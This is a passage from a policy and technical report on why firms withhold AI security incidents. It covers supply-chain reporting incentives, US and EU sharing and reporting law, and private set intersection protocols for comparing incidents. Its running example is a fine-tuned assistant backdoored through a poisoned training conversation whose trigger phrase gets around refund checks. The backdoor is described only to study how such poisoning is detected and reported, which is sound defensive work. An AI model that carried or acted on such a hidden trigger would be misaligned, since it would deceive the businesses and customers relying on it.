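Survey evidence on why firms keep quiet is limited and old. In a 2002 *InformationWeek* survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48 per cent of companies said they notify no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent notified a sharing centre. A lack of incidents can hardly explain this. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, in *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches*, cite a 2001 survey in which over 90 per cent of respondents had detected a breach within the past year.

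Gal-Or and Ghose mention a 2002 report in which IT executives were more concerned about consumer confidence than about the direct financial losses from breaches. Their concern may have been justified, since Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies that found a drop in companies' market value after they announced a breach. Those announcements were public, though, and a report to a closed network should do less damage, provided that it doesn't leak.

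In *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity*, Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues (2022) describe organisations that withhold records of intrusions to avoid revealing how badly they were affected. They also cite research suggesting that people would be more motivated to share through a decentralised system that protects privacy. Several of the team work for Tune Insight, which presumably has a commercial interest in such systems. They expect privacy to lower the cost of reporting, but nobody has measured whether it would halve that cost, as in the example.

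*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the opinions of more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research, who ranked information sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security. Gekker and colleagues write that failures found by one organisation often remain unknown to others until they happen again, and that firms need to be confident that sharing information won't expose them to disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive risk. They don't estimate how many incidents firms keep to themselves. Three of the co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and the paper discloses that some of the recommendations could benefit the company.

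Gekker and colleagues think the main obstacle is a lack of suitable institutions and technical systems. Judging by the economic models, a new institution would probably change little unless it reduces what firms lose by reporting, makes failures to report easier to notice, or pays the finder.

### Accusing suppliers and alarming customers

A firm that reports a poisoned dataset or model usually accuses a business partner as well as the attacker, whereas a bank that reports a phishing email to an ordinary sharing centre accuses only the criminal who sent it.

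Suppose product maker A discovers the backdoor. By reporting it, A would in effect accuse the fine-tuning firm of selling it a dangerous model. A needs that firm's cooperation to get a clean model, and may have built its whole product around the old one. It also risks accusing the wrong supplier in front of that supplier's other customers. A private complaint is safer for A, but then the supplier decides whether to warn anyone else.

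The dataset supplier has even less incentive to report a fault. A warning gives all its customers a reason to leave at the same time, including those who would never have noticed a problem. The supplier might still report the fault if it expects a customer to discover it anyway, since customers will probably be angrier if the supplier hid it.

The fine-tuning firm is both a customer and a supplier. If it blames the dataset, it draws attention to its own lapse.

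### How information reaches a rival

The fine-tuning firm might tell only the base-model developer, which is not its competitor. But the developer also supplies product maker C, which competes with the fine-tuning firm's customers. Research on retailers that buy from the same manufacturer deals with a similar problem, although the secrets there are about sales and costs, not security.

*Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* distinguishes two effects of a retailer sharing information with a manufacturer. The *direct effect* comes from what the two firms then do differently. The *leakage effect* comes from what other retailers do after inferring the information from those changes. For example, a manufacturer that learns of strong demand might raise its wholesale price, and the other retailers could guess why, even if nobody broke a promise of confidentiality.

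In that model, the direct effect always discourages retailers from sharing. The leakage effect discourages them from sharing what they know about demand but encourages them to share their costs. One explanation is that rivals can be led to produce less when they know a retailer has low costs. News of a security lapse is unlikely to make rivals cut back, so a firm that reports one probably can't count on a similar benefit.

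The same inference is possible in the refund case. If the base-model developer suddenly drops the conversations from its training plans, or starts to block the odd phrase for all its customers, C may work out that somebody has found a fault. This gives C a useful but vague warning, and may also reveal who found the fault. Even a firm that reports nothing can give itself away. *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain* examines how a firm's orders reveal what it knows to a competitor through their common supplier. An urgent request for a replacement dataset could reveal an incident in the same way.

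A partner may also pass information on deliberately. In *Revenue Sharing and Information Leakage in a Supply Chain*, a supplier can profit by showing one retailer's order to a competing retailer. It has less reason to do so when its contract gives it a share of the retailers' revenue than when it only charges them a wholesale price. According to *Supply Chain Contracts That Prevent Information Leakage*, such leaks are often why retailers abandon schemes for sharing forecasts with a supplier.

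Information given to a sharing centre can also reach outsiders. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in January 2003 the security company NGSS accused CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, of passing NGSS's reports to third parties that included potential competitors. NGSS then cut ties with CERT. In another incident, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

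Payment can overcome some of this reluctance. *Vertical information exchange in a supply chain with duopoly retailers* (Zhang, 2002) found that two competing retailers voluntarily share nothing with their manufacturer, but that under some conditions side payments lead to full sharing, which benefits all three. In the six-firm example, the other five could cover the finder's cost by paying 0.6 each for a warning worth 2. They would have to agree on this in advance, because a firm can't judge what a warning is worth before hearing it and has no reason to pay afterwards. Gordon and colleagues warn that badly designed incentives could encourage breaches. A firm that earns money from reporting poisoned data might be tempted to exaggerate what it finds or even plant poisoned data itself.

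### Small groups bound by contracts

Firms in a supply chain might be expected to share more readily than the thousands of firms in a national network, because they deal with one another for years, they have contracts, and there may be only a handful of them.

Repetition helps, as the six-firm example shows, but keeping the group small doesn't help by itself. With the same figures, a group of twenty firms needs a *d* of only 0.63, because each member receives many warnings for every one it sends. A group of three needs 0.90, and in a group of two, reporting is never worthwhile. A small group has an advantage only if its members notice more often when someone withholds a report, or if reporting to a few trusted firms costs less. If the cost falls by half, the group of three needs 0.64, which is less than the six firms need at full cost.

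One firm also has to share first. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm that commits to sharing before its rival joins shares more than it would if both decided at the same time, and the rival then shares more too. A large base-model developer could go first by publishing its own incidents before asking its customers for theirs.

Contracts probably make the most difference, because they can replace the threat of exclusion with a penalty. If a contract requires a firm to report incidents and half of all unreported incidents are discovered, a penalty of more than 6 makes a report that costs 3 worthwhile, even for a firm that gives no weight to the future. Unlike exclusion, a penalty also doesn't deprive the other members of later warnings.

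Contracts are limited because they only connect firms that buy from or sell to each other. The fine-tuning firm has contracts with A, B, the base-model developer and the dataset supplier, but none with C. A contractual warning can reach C only through the dataset supplier or the base-model developer, and of these two, only the supplier is sure to know that C needs it. C therefore most needs a clause in its own contract with the supplier that requires the supplier to pass on any credible report of a fault without naming the customer who found it.

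## What does the law protect, forbid or require when firms share?

A contract can require a supplier to pass on a warning, but the firm that sends one also needs to know who can sue it or use the warning against it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects firms from lawsuits over sharing, but not from lawsuits over the lapse they report. As of 5 December 2026, the act was due to expire in six days. The European Union has no such protection. It encourages firms to share voluntarily and requires some to report certain incidents to the authorities.

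### What the 2015 Act covers

The Act allows private firms to share *cyber threat indicators* and *defensive measures* with one another and with the federal government. Its definition of an indicator is broader than the usual one, because it takes in any information necessary to describe or identify:

- attempts to probe a system for weaknesses;
- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one or defeating a security control;
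- a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping the attacker;
- an attacker's remote control of a compromised system;
- the harm that an incident caused or could cause; or
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law prohibits its disclosure.

A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. A defensive measure is something applied to a system to detect, prevent or mitigate such a threat or a vulnerability.

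The main benefit for a firm is protection from lawsuits. A court must promptly dismiss a claim against a private firm for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act. Reports to the government generally qualify only if they go through the Department of Homeland Security's own process. In the refund case, the dataset supplier could not sue the fine-tuning firm merely because a qualifying warning had cost it sales. Product makers A and B could still sue the fine-tuning firm for selling them a backdoored model, because that claim is about the sale, not the warning.

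The Act also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, which otherwise makes competitors nervous about exchanging information. The exemption does not allow competitors to fix prices, divide up a market, organise a boycott, or exchange customer lists or competitive plans. A list of everyone who bought the bad dataset would be the quickest way to find the victims, but it is also a customer list, so the supplier would do better to warn its customers itself. Members should also decide separately whether to stop buying from the supplier, since a joint decision could look like a boycott.

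Information shared under the Act is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Authorities may not use it to regulate the sender's lawful activities, although it may inform new rules on the security of information systems. These limits don't extend to the underlying facts, so a regulator that hears about the refund backdoor from a shop can still investigate.

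In return, before a firm shares an indicator, it must remove any information that it knows identifies a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of a phishing email, in which the sender's address relates to the threat but the recipients' names usually do not. The duty seems workable, since the Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal data shared in violation of the Act.

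The Act also gives some legal weight to labels such as AMBER, because a recipient must comply with lawful restrictions that the sender places on an indicator. Ignoring them carries no specific penalty, but a recipient that does so arguably no longer complies with the Act and could lose its protection from lawsuits. A sender could therefore add a restriction that the Traffic Light Protocol lacks, such as a ban on using the report to win customers.

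### Three items from the refund case

The Act does not specifically address AI, and no court or agency seems to have decided how its definitions apply to poisoned data or backdoored models. The analysis below is therefore based on the Act's wording.

**A tampered model file.** Suppose an intruder has also replaced product maker B's copy of the tuned model with an altered one. This is an unauthorised effort to harm the integrity of information in B's system, so the file's hash and a description of the change should both qualify as indicators. The attack doesn't need to have succeeded, because DHS and DOJ guidance includes malware that a manufacturer finds on its network before it has run.

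It is less clear that B could share the whole file, because the Act covers only what is necessary to describe or identify the threat. If the intruder attached a trojan, B can extract it and share it without the weights. But B may need the whole file to show the attack if the intruder altered the weights themselves. Those weights belong largely to the fine-tuning firm and the base-model developer, and the Act does not override trade secrets or other intellectual property rights.

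The poisoned training example, one of the 300 conversations, is a harder case. The outside contributor had permission to submit conversations, so a sceptical judge might ask what was unauthorised. The best answer is probably that this permission did not cover sabotage, and that the conversation shows how to get around the check on refunds. The Act excludes actions that *solely* violate a consumer's terms of service, but planting a backdoor goes well beyond that.

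The conversation might also contain a real shopper's name, which the fine-tuning firm would have to remove. The report would still need the hash of the original conversation to match other firms' copies, and the firm would have to consider whether anyone could recover the name from that hash.

The behavioural test, with twenty refund requests that contain the phrase and twenty that don't, fits the definition of a defensive measure better than that of an indicator, because it is a procedure for detecting a vulnerability. The protection from lawsuits and the antitrust exemption cover both categories. A suspected vulnerability is enough, so product maker A could share a test before proving that anyone had planted the backdoor. The Act would not cover a test for ordinary mistakes, such as whether the assistant misquotes delivery times, even if the firms would find it useful.

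Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel similarly says there is a good argument that the definitions already cover much of what is needed for AI. But Daniel also wants Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a model on the answers of another company's model.

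Firms may hesitate even if this reading is right. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, convened experts from government, industry and universities for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Several of them named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and better threat sharing is one of the report's 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the full report also says that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason firms are reluctant to share information about AI tools, and that the Act's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report. The GAO report mostly concerns how attackers and defenders use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoned models.

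### Two lapses and a stopgap

Congress originally passed the Act for ten years. According to Bureaucracy Times, it lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* that the February renewal was retroactive to 30 September 2025. Firms that shared during the gaps therefore appear to be protected, but they could not have known this at the time. A firm with an embarrassing report to send would be unwise to assume that Congress will cover another lapse retroactively.

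The Act was next due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). If it expires, firms may still share, and reports they have already sent stay protected. New reports would have only whatever protection other laws and the firms' contracts provide.

Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the bill would renew the Act to 2035, but the Senate version would not.

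The Senate dispute over renewing the Act is mostly about online speech, not threat sharing. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, will support a long renewal only if it also stops federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act to 2035, one of them without any changes. The Trump administration's cyber officials also want a straightforward renewal. Six days before the Act was due to expire, Congress had not resolved the dispute.

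The Congressional Research Service warns that without the Act, exchanges between firms and even the market for cyber security services may collapse. Nothing so drastic happened during the two lapses, though the longer one lasted only six weeks. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, but that uncertainty about the law had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. The head of an established network can easily see whether its members still share, but not how many other networks never started. A network for AI supply chains would be new, so it has more to lose from a short-term law than the Cyber Threat Alliance does.

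### What stays exposed

Even when its protections fully apply, the Act doesn't stop a court from ordering a firm to produce its own logs, datasets and internal emails. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a stage known as *discovery*. The Congressional Research Service mentions court proceedings as an example of the Act's protection from disclosure, but the text is fairly narrow. Under it, a firm does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection by giving an indicator to the federal government.

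A firm also can't count on legal privilege to keep an investigation secret. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give a security company's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over the breach. Capital One, which had hired the company, argued that the report was prepared for the lawsuit, but the court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway.

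In the refund case, A and B could use discovery to obtain the 300 conversations and the messages in which the engineer described finding them. The fine-tuning firm can't safely delete these, because a firm that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence. A sharing network's rule on preserving evidence therefore matters most after a near miss, when nobody yet expects a lawsuit and the firm could otherwise let its logs expire.

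The training recipe is easier to protect because the fine-tuning firm can leave it out of its report. A trade secret is legally protected only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so sending the recipe to other members without a confidentiality agreement could end that protection.

Confidentiality clauses are a more serious obstacle. The contract for the dataset might forbid the buyer to disclose anything about the data, including defects. The Act authorises sharing despite other laws and bars lawsuits over it, but under another provision the Act does not override contracts between firms. If the supplier sued for breach of confidentiality, each side could cite one of these provisions, and no court seems to have settled which prevails. The supplier could also retaliate without suing, by refusing to renew the contract. It would be easier to agree in the original contract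 that either side may send indicators of a security fault to a named sharing centre.

Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, companies listed on a US stock exchange must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A network's promise of confidentiality doesn't suspend this duty. If a listed base-model developer told other members that an incident was serious but told investors nothing, the private report could be used as evidence against it. The members that received the report might also have to avoid trading the developer's shares.

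### Aviation's limited immunity

SAFE's draft does not reduce these risks. TinyFish quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and points out that a claimant's lawyer can request the records SAFE tells members to preserve.

Pilots get more protection when they report to NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally waives the fine or licence suspension for an inadvertent violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still record the violation. The FAA also may not use the report as evidence, with limited exceptions for accidents and crimes. TinyFish credits this arrangement with more than a million reports and no breach of a reporter's identity.

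An exact copy of aviation's reporting system would do little for AI firms. Pilots mainly fear the authority that licenses them, and that authority can promise not to punish them. The fine-tuning firm mainly fears that its customers will sue, and neither SAFE nor a regulator can waive their right to do so. Aviation's system doesn't stop passengers from suing an airline either. Only legislation could give AI firms protection comparable to what pilots get.

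A possible model is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require firms in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA. The law keeps those reports, and documents written solely to prepare them, out of discovery and evidence. Logs and other underlying records remain available to the courts. A similar rule for voluntary AI reports would let the fine-tuning firm write a candid account for the other members without A's lawyers being able to obtain it or use it as evidence. A and B would keep their right to compensation.

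### Meetings with the government

Firms also need to discuss things that are neither indicators nor defensive measures. After the refund backdoor, for example, several AI firms and CISA might want to meet to decide which models to check first and when to tell the public. Firms used to hold such meetings through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt from the public-access rules that apply to most federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security closed CIPAC in March 2025.

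According to the think tank FDD (2026), companies still had no confirmation in February 2026 that ANCHOR, the planned successor to CIPAC, would offer CIPAC's legal protections. An official said that all 15 sector councils had received a briefing on the proposal, but several of the sectors' representatives said they had heard little or nothing concrete. Until they get that confirmation, firms have good reason to send the government technical indicators, which the 2015 Act covers, and to be more careful in joint discussions.

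### European sharing and reporting rules

The EU's rules on sharing between firms are mainly in the NIS2 Directive and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the financial sector. Both laws also require firms to make reports, as do the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

| Law | What firms may share voluntarily | What they must report to authorities | Does the reporting duty apply in December 2026? |
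|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Threats, near misses and indicators, among important organisations and their suppliers | Significant incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | Yes, where the member state has passed its national law |
| DORA | Threat intelligence, among financial firms | Major computer-related incidents | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities and near misses, to authorities, from December 2027 | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in products, with a first warning within 24 hours | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
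| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | No special arrangement | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No special arrangement | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Originally due in August 2026, but subject to a proposed delay of the high-risk rules |

NIS2 suits a supply chain better than DORA because it lets the organisations it covers, such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers, bring their suppliers into a sharing arrangement. A hospital could invite the maker of its AI assistant and the firm that tuned the model. DORA's arrangements are for trusted communities of financial firms, although they can set terms on which technology suppliers take part. Under both laws, members have to tell the authorities that they have joined. Neither law includes protection from lawsuits or an antitrust exemption like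 those in the 2015 Act, and European rules on competition and personal data still apply.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. In the refund case, nobody has used the backdoor, so it isn't an *exploited* vulnerability. It might still be a severe incident, because that category includes incidents that are capable of harming a product's ability to protect important data or functions. This reading is also untested, and it depends on whether an assistant that runs on its maker's servers counts as a product under the Act. If the reading is right and the assistant counts, A would have 24 hours to send a first warning.

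From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component to tell whoever makes or maintains it. This is the closest thing in these laws to a compulsory warning up the supply chain. The requirement would probably cover a faulty model but perhaps not a faulty dataset, because the Act defines components as software or hardware.

The AI Act is less relevant to near misses, because it counts an incident as serious only if it involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a disruption of critical infrastructure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that as of July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027.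 The delay would not affect A, because answering shop customers is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

### When a compulsory report affects a voluntary one

The Congressional Research Service describes voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting in the United States as complementary. The 2015 Act allows information to flow continually and in all directions, which may prevent an incident, while CIRCIA has firms report to the government only after an incident. CIRCIA's reporting duty doesn't apply yet. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which has been under review at the White House since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

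A compulsory report can make voluntary sharing easier. If A has to investigate the backdoor and describe it to a regulator, it has already done much of the work and given up some of the secrecy. Sending the trigger phrase to other firms then takes little extra work and sacrifices little more secrecy. The regulator may also warn firms that A doesn't know about, such as product maker C.

But a voluntary report also shows when a firm knew about a problem. If A tells a sharing network about the backdoor on Monday and the regulator on Thursday, the first message is evidence that A missed the 24-hour deadline. A's lawyers may therefore delay the message to the network while they decide whether the duty applies, and C would get the warning days later. NIS2 reduces the risk somewhat, because notifying an authority does not in itself increase a firm's liability and a voluntary notification creates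 no additional obligations. The authority can still penalise the firm for poor security.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues that one system can seldom serve both learning and accountability, because firms won't volunteer information to a body that may fine them for it. It suggests a separate system for each. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. The paper also cites an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. This is encouraging, but an airline can report a bird strike without admitting a mistake or accusing a supplier, and the fine-tuning firm would have to do both.

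## How can firms compare incidents without showing them to one another?

A firm that worries about lawsuits may want to know whether anyone else has found the same poisoned dataset before it discloses its own discovery. Cryptographic protocols let firms find the items their lists have in common while keeping the rest secret. Two firms can compare thousands of items in seconds, and larger groups can do it in minutes or hours. For AI incidents, the main limitation is that practical protocols find only exact matches, so they miss a tampered model that somebody has re-saved or fine-tuned.

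### Why exchanging hashes is not enough

The obvious method is for both firms to hash their items, exchange the hashes and look for matches. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the lists look meaningless to anyone who doesn't hold the same items.

A recipient can uncover hashed items by hashing every possible item and checking which results appear on the other firm's list. The common IPv4 format allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, internet addresses, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes. Names of public models are even easier to guess. Malspark counted about 3.3 million model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. If product maker C sent a rival the hashed names of the models it had downloaded, the rival could recover the names almost at once.

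Preuveneers and Joosen suggest hashing two details together, such as an internet address and a port number, so that there are too many combinations to list in advance. This raises the number of possibilities to about 280 trillion, which would slow down a guesser but probably not stop one with a few graphics cards. The firms also get a match only if both details are the same. Adding a secret key to the hash keeps outsiders from guessing, but every member needs the key to make comparable hashes, so any member can still guess.

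Nobody can identify a private model's file from its hash by guessing, because they would have to guess billions of bytes correctly. Only someone who already has the file will recognise the hash, so two firms can safely compare such hashes directly. Other AI indicators vary in how easy they are to guess. A long customer-service conversation is practically impossible to guess, but a short message such as "I want my money back" is easy. A two-word trigger phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has only 2.5 billion possibilities, fewer than the number of IPv4 addresses.

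### Two firms and two secret powers

*Private set intersection* solves the guessing problem for two firms. *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025) defines it as a protocol in which two parties compute the intersection of their sets and learn nothing about the elements outside it. One of the simplest versions works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. For example, (x³)⁵ and (x⁵)³ both equal x¹⁵.

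Suppose C wants to know whether any of its datasets is on the fine-tuning firm's list of bad ones. The two firms first turn each dataset into a number, using the same public hash function. Each firm then picks a secret exponent. They do all calculations modulo a prime number, which means they divide each result by the prime and keep only the remainder.

In this toy case, the prime is 23, the fine-tuning firm's secret power is 3 and C's is 5. The fine-tuning firm's list has one bad dataset, which hashes to 4. C's list has the same dataset and another one, which hashes to 9.

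| | Dataset that both hold | Dataset that only C holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed value | 4 | 9 |
| Raised to C's power, 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Then raised to the fine-tuning firm's power, 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Other route: raised to 3 first | 18 | Not sent |
| Then raised to 5 | 3 | Not sent |

1. C sends 12 and 8 to the fine-tuning firm.
2. The fine-tuning firm raises both to its own power and returns 3 and 6, in the same order. It also sends 18, which represents its bad dataset.
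3. C raises 18 to its own power and gets 3. This matches the first of the two returned values, so C knows that its first dataset is bad.

The fine-tuning firm has seen only 12 and 8, which it can't connect to any dataset. But it learns how many datasets C entered, and C learns how many are on the bad list.

With a prime as small as 23, either firm could find the other's power by trying them all. Real systems use primes of more than 600 digits, or elliptic curves, which give similar protection with shorter numbers. Their security depends on the *decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption*, which is that someone who knows g, gᵃ and gᵇ, but not the secret powers a and b, can't feasibly distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random number. As a result, C can't guess an item and check whether the fine-tuning firm's value came from it. Cryptographers have relied on the assumption for decades, but nobody has proved it,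 and a sufficiently large quantum computer would break it.

C can still test a guess by entering an item it doesn't hold, but it needs the fine-tuning firm's help for every guess, and that firm can limit how many items C enters.

### The version used in practice

Many practical systems use an *oblivious pseudorandom function*, a keyed hash that two parties compute together. One party supplies the key and the other supplies the item, and neither sees what the other supplied. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses a version that also works with powers.

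With the same toy numbers, the fine-tuning firm's key is the power 3. C disguises its item, 4, by raising it to a random power that it uses only once, say 2, and sends the result, 16. The fine-tuning firm raises 16 to its key and returns the result, 2. C then removes the disguise by raising this to the power 6, which in this arithmetic undoes the power 2, and gets 18. C has now computed 4 raised to the fine-tuning firm's key without seeing the key or revealing the 4. An ordinary hash then turns 18 into the output.

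The fine-tuning firm can process its list once and give the same outputs to every member that wants to check its data. This suits the refund case because only one firm has found the backdoor. The fine-tuning firm would enter the 300 bad conversations, and the other members would enter everything they train on. C and the base-model developer would each learn that they hold the conversations, even though neither had noticed anything wrong.

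Services already use private set intersection to warn people that their passwords have appeared in a data breach and to find out which of a user's contacts have joined a messaging app, according to *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026). In *Anonymous CTI Sharing*, Mousa, Lameski and colleagues add a protocol of this kind to OpenCTI, a popular open-source threat intelligence platform. The protocol works with the STIX format and lets two organisations find and publish the indicators they have in common.

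Comparing incidents privately takes little time. Preuveneers and Joosen needed about 0.65 seconds to compare 1,000 confidential attributes from each of two parties, and about 6.8 seconds for 10,000. The time grew almost in proportion to the number of items, so ten million training conversations might take around two hours on their fairly ordinary hardware. A trusted third party that saw both lists could compare 10,000 attributes in less than 0.02 seconds. But a network that handles a few AI incidents a month would gain little from the extra speed, so the choice depends mainly on whether its members have a third party they trust.

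Comparing lists in pairs becomes tedious as more firms join. Six firms need 15 comparisons, and a hundred need 4,950. Simão's *PriVeil Circle* nevertheless uses pairwise comparison in a system that matches the keywords, or tags, in security reports. The system's other component first groups members with similar reports, and a coordinator then pairs them up, round by round. A member can leave before any round. Simão developed the system with real reports from NAV, which runs Portugal's air traffic control, after removing the personal data.

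Simão chose to compare in pairs because a single intersection across all members' lists would be too strict. It would leave out a problem that two firms shared if a third firm didn't have it.

### Points on a curve

Another option is threshold matching, which reveals an item only if at least a set number of members hold it, for example three out of six. It relies on *secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, but a parabola takes three, so someone who has only two points on a parabola can't tell which parabola it is.

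In Arpaci and colleagues' protocol, each item has its own curve. Members calculate the curve from the item and a shared secret key, so any two members that hold the same item get the same curve without talking to each other. Every curve passes through zero at position 0, and that zero serves as the item's marker. Each member has its own position and sends only the curve's height there to a *collector*, which doesn't have the key.

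Suppose the fine-tuning firm, the base-model developer and C have all flagged the same conversation as odd, but none is sure enough to report it. The network's threshold is three. The conversation's curve has height 5i + 2i² modulo 23 at position i.

| Firm | Position | Height it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning firm | 1 | 7 |
| Product maker C | 2 | 18 |
| Base-model developer | 3 | 10 |

For these three positions, the collector can work out the height at position 0 by taking three times the first value, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. This gives 21 − 54 + 10 = −23, which is 0 modulo 23. The three points therefore belong to the same item. If the developer had flagged a different conversation and sent 15, the result would have been −18, or 5 modulo 23, and the collector would have found no match. (Here, an accidental match has a chance of one in 23. The real protocol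 uses a prime of about two billion billion.)

If only two of the firms had flagged the conversation, the collector could not have told that their two points matched, because any two points lie on some parabola that passes through zero at position 0.

When the collector finds a match, it tells the three firms which of their entries matched. The collector learns that the entries match, but not what they contain. Each firm knows that at least two others share its suspicion, and the firms can decide whether to discuss it openly.

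### Which points belong together?

The points look random, so the collector doesn't know which ones to combine. If six members each enter 1,000 items, there are 20 ways to choose three members and a billion ways to choose one item from each, which makes 20 billion combinations. The members could label their points, but the collector would then also see matches below the threshold.

Arpaci and colleagues instead have each member put its points into a table with numbered slots. The secret key determines each item's slot, so the same item goes into the same slot in every member's table. Members fill the empty slots with random numbers. The collector only has to combine points from slots with the same number.

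Each slot holds only one point, so some items don't get in. With a single table, the collector would miss up to 37 per cent of matches. The members therefore make 20 tables with different arrangements, which cuts the chance of missing a given match to less than one in a trillion. For the six firms, this comes to about 1.2 million combinations instead of 20 billion.

The work grows in proportion to the length of the lists, but much faster with the number of members. A group of 33 members contains 5,456 possible sets of three, and a group of 100 contains 161,700.

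### What the tests found

Arpaci and colleagues tested their protocol on connection logs from CANARIE, which provides internet access to Canadian research and educational institutions. Over 100 of these institutions currently send their logs in readable form to a joint programme for detecting attacks. The programme looks for outside addresses that contact at least three institutions within an hour. Arpaci and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this type of rule detected 95 per cent of attacks on multiple institutions.

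The test used a week of logs from 54 institutions, of which an average of 33 had data in any given hour. The longest list each hour averaged about 144,000 addresses. The collector took an average of 170 seconds, and at most 438, to find the matches for an hour of logs. The previous best protocol would have needed several days. In direct comparisons, the new one was 33 to 23,066 times faster. These times leave out each member's work to create its points, which Arpaci and colleagues found had become the slower step.

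Researchers at Delft University of Technology have taken two other approaches. Guan, van Assen and Erkin (2024), in *Collective Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection Protocols for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, distinguish three versions of threshold matching by who learns the result:

- In the *individual* version, one member learns which of its own items reach the threshold.
- In the *all* version, every member learns this about its own items.
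- In the *collective* version, every member learns all the items that reach the threshold, including those it doesn't hold.

Arpaci and colleagues' protocol is of the second kind. With it, the dataset supplier would learn nothing unless it had also flagged the conversation. With the collective version, the supplier would learn of the hash even if it hadn't flagged the conversation, and could then search its stock for a match. But Guan and colleagues point out that the collective version doesn't suit some secrets, such as flaws in a firm's own software, which the firm wouldn't want to reveal to members that don't share them.

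Guan and colleagues build the collective version by running an existing individual protocol once for each member and then privately merging the results. On a laptop, the first step took 159 seconds for five members with 128 items each, and 5,495 seconds, or about an hour and a half, for nine members with 1,024 items each. Merging never took more than 8 seconds. Guan and colleagues consider this too slow for ordinary threat intelligence, where lists can have millions of entries. It might be fast enough for an AI network, since a member is unlikely to have a thousand suspicious items at once. However, they set up the merging step for internet addresses, and merging could take longer for hashes, which have vastly more possible values.

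*Privacy Preserving Collaborative Attack Campaign Detection*, a master's thesis (Palanimurugan Vasanthakumari, 2026), uses *Bloom filters*. A Bloom filter is a long row of zeros and ones that summarises a list. Each item on the list is hashed to choose several positions, which are set to one. To check whether an item is on the list, a firm hashes it and checks whether all of its positions are one. This occasionally gives a false yes, because other items may have set the same positions to one.

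Each member encrypts its filter and sends it to a cloud server. The encryption is *homomorphic*, so the server can calculate with the encrypted values without reading them. For each position in the filter, the server calculates whether at least the threshold number of members have a one there. The members then decrypt the resulting filter together. All of them must take part, so one offline member delays the result for everyone.

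| | Arpaci and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Palanimurugan Vasanthakumari |
|---|---|---|---|
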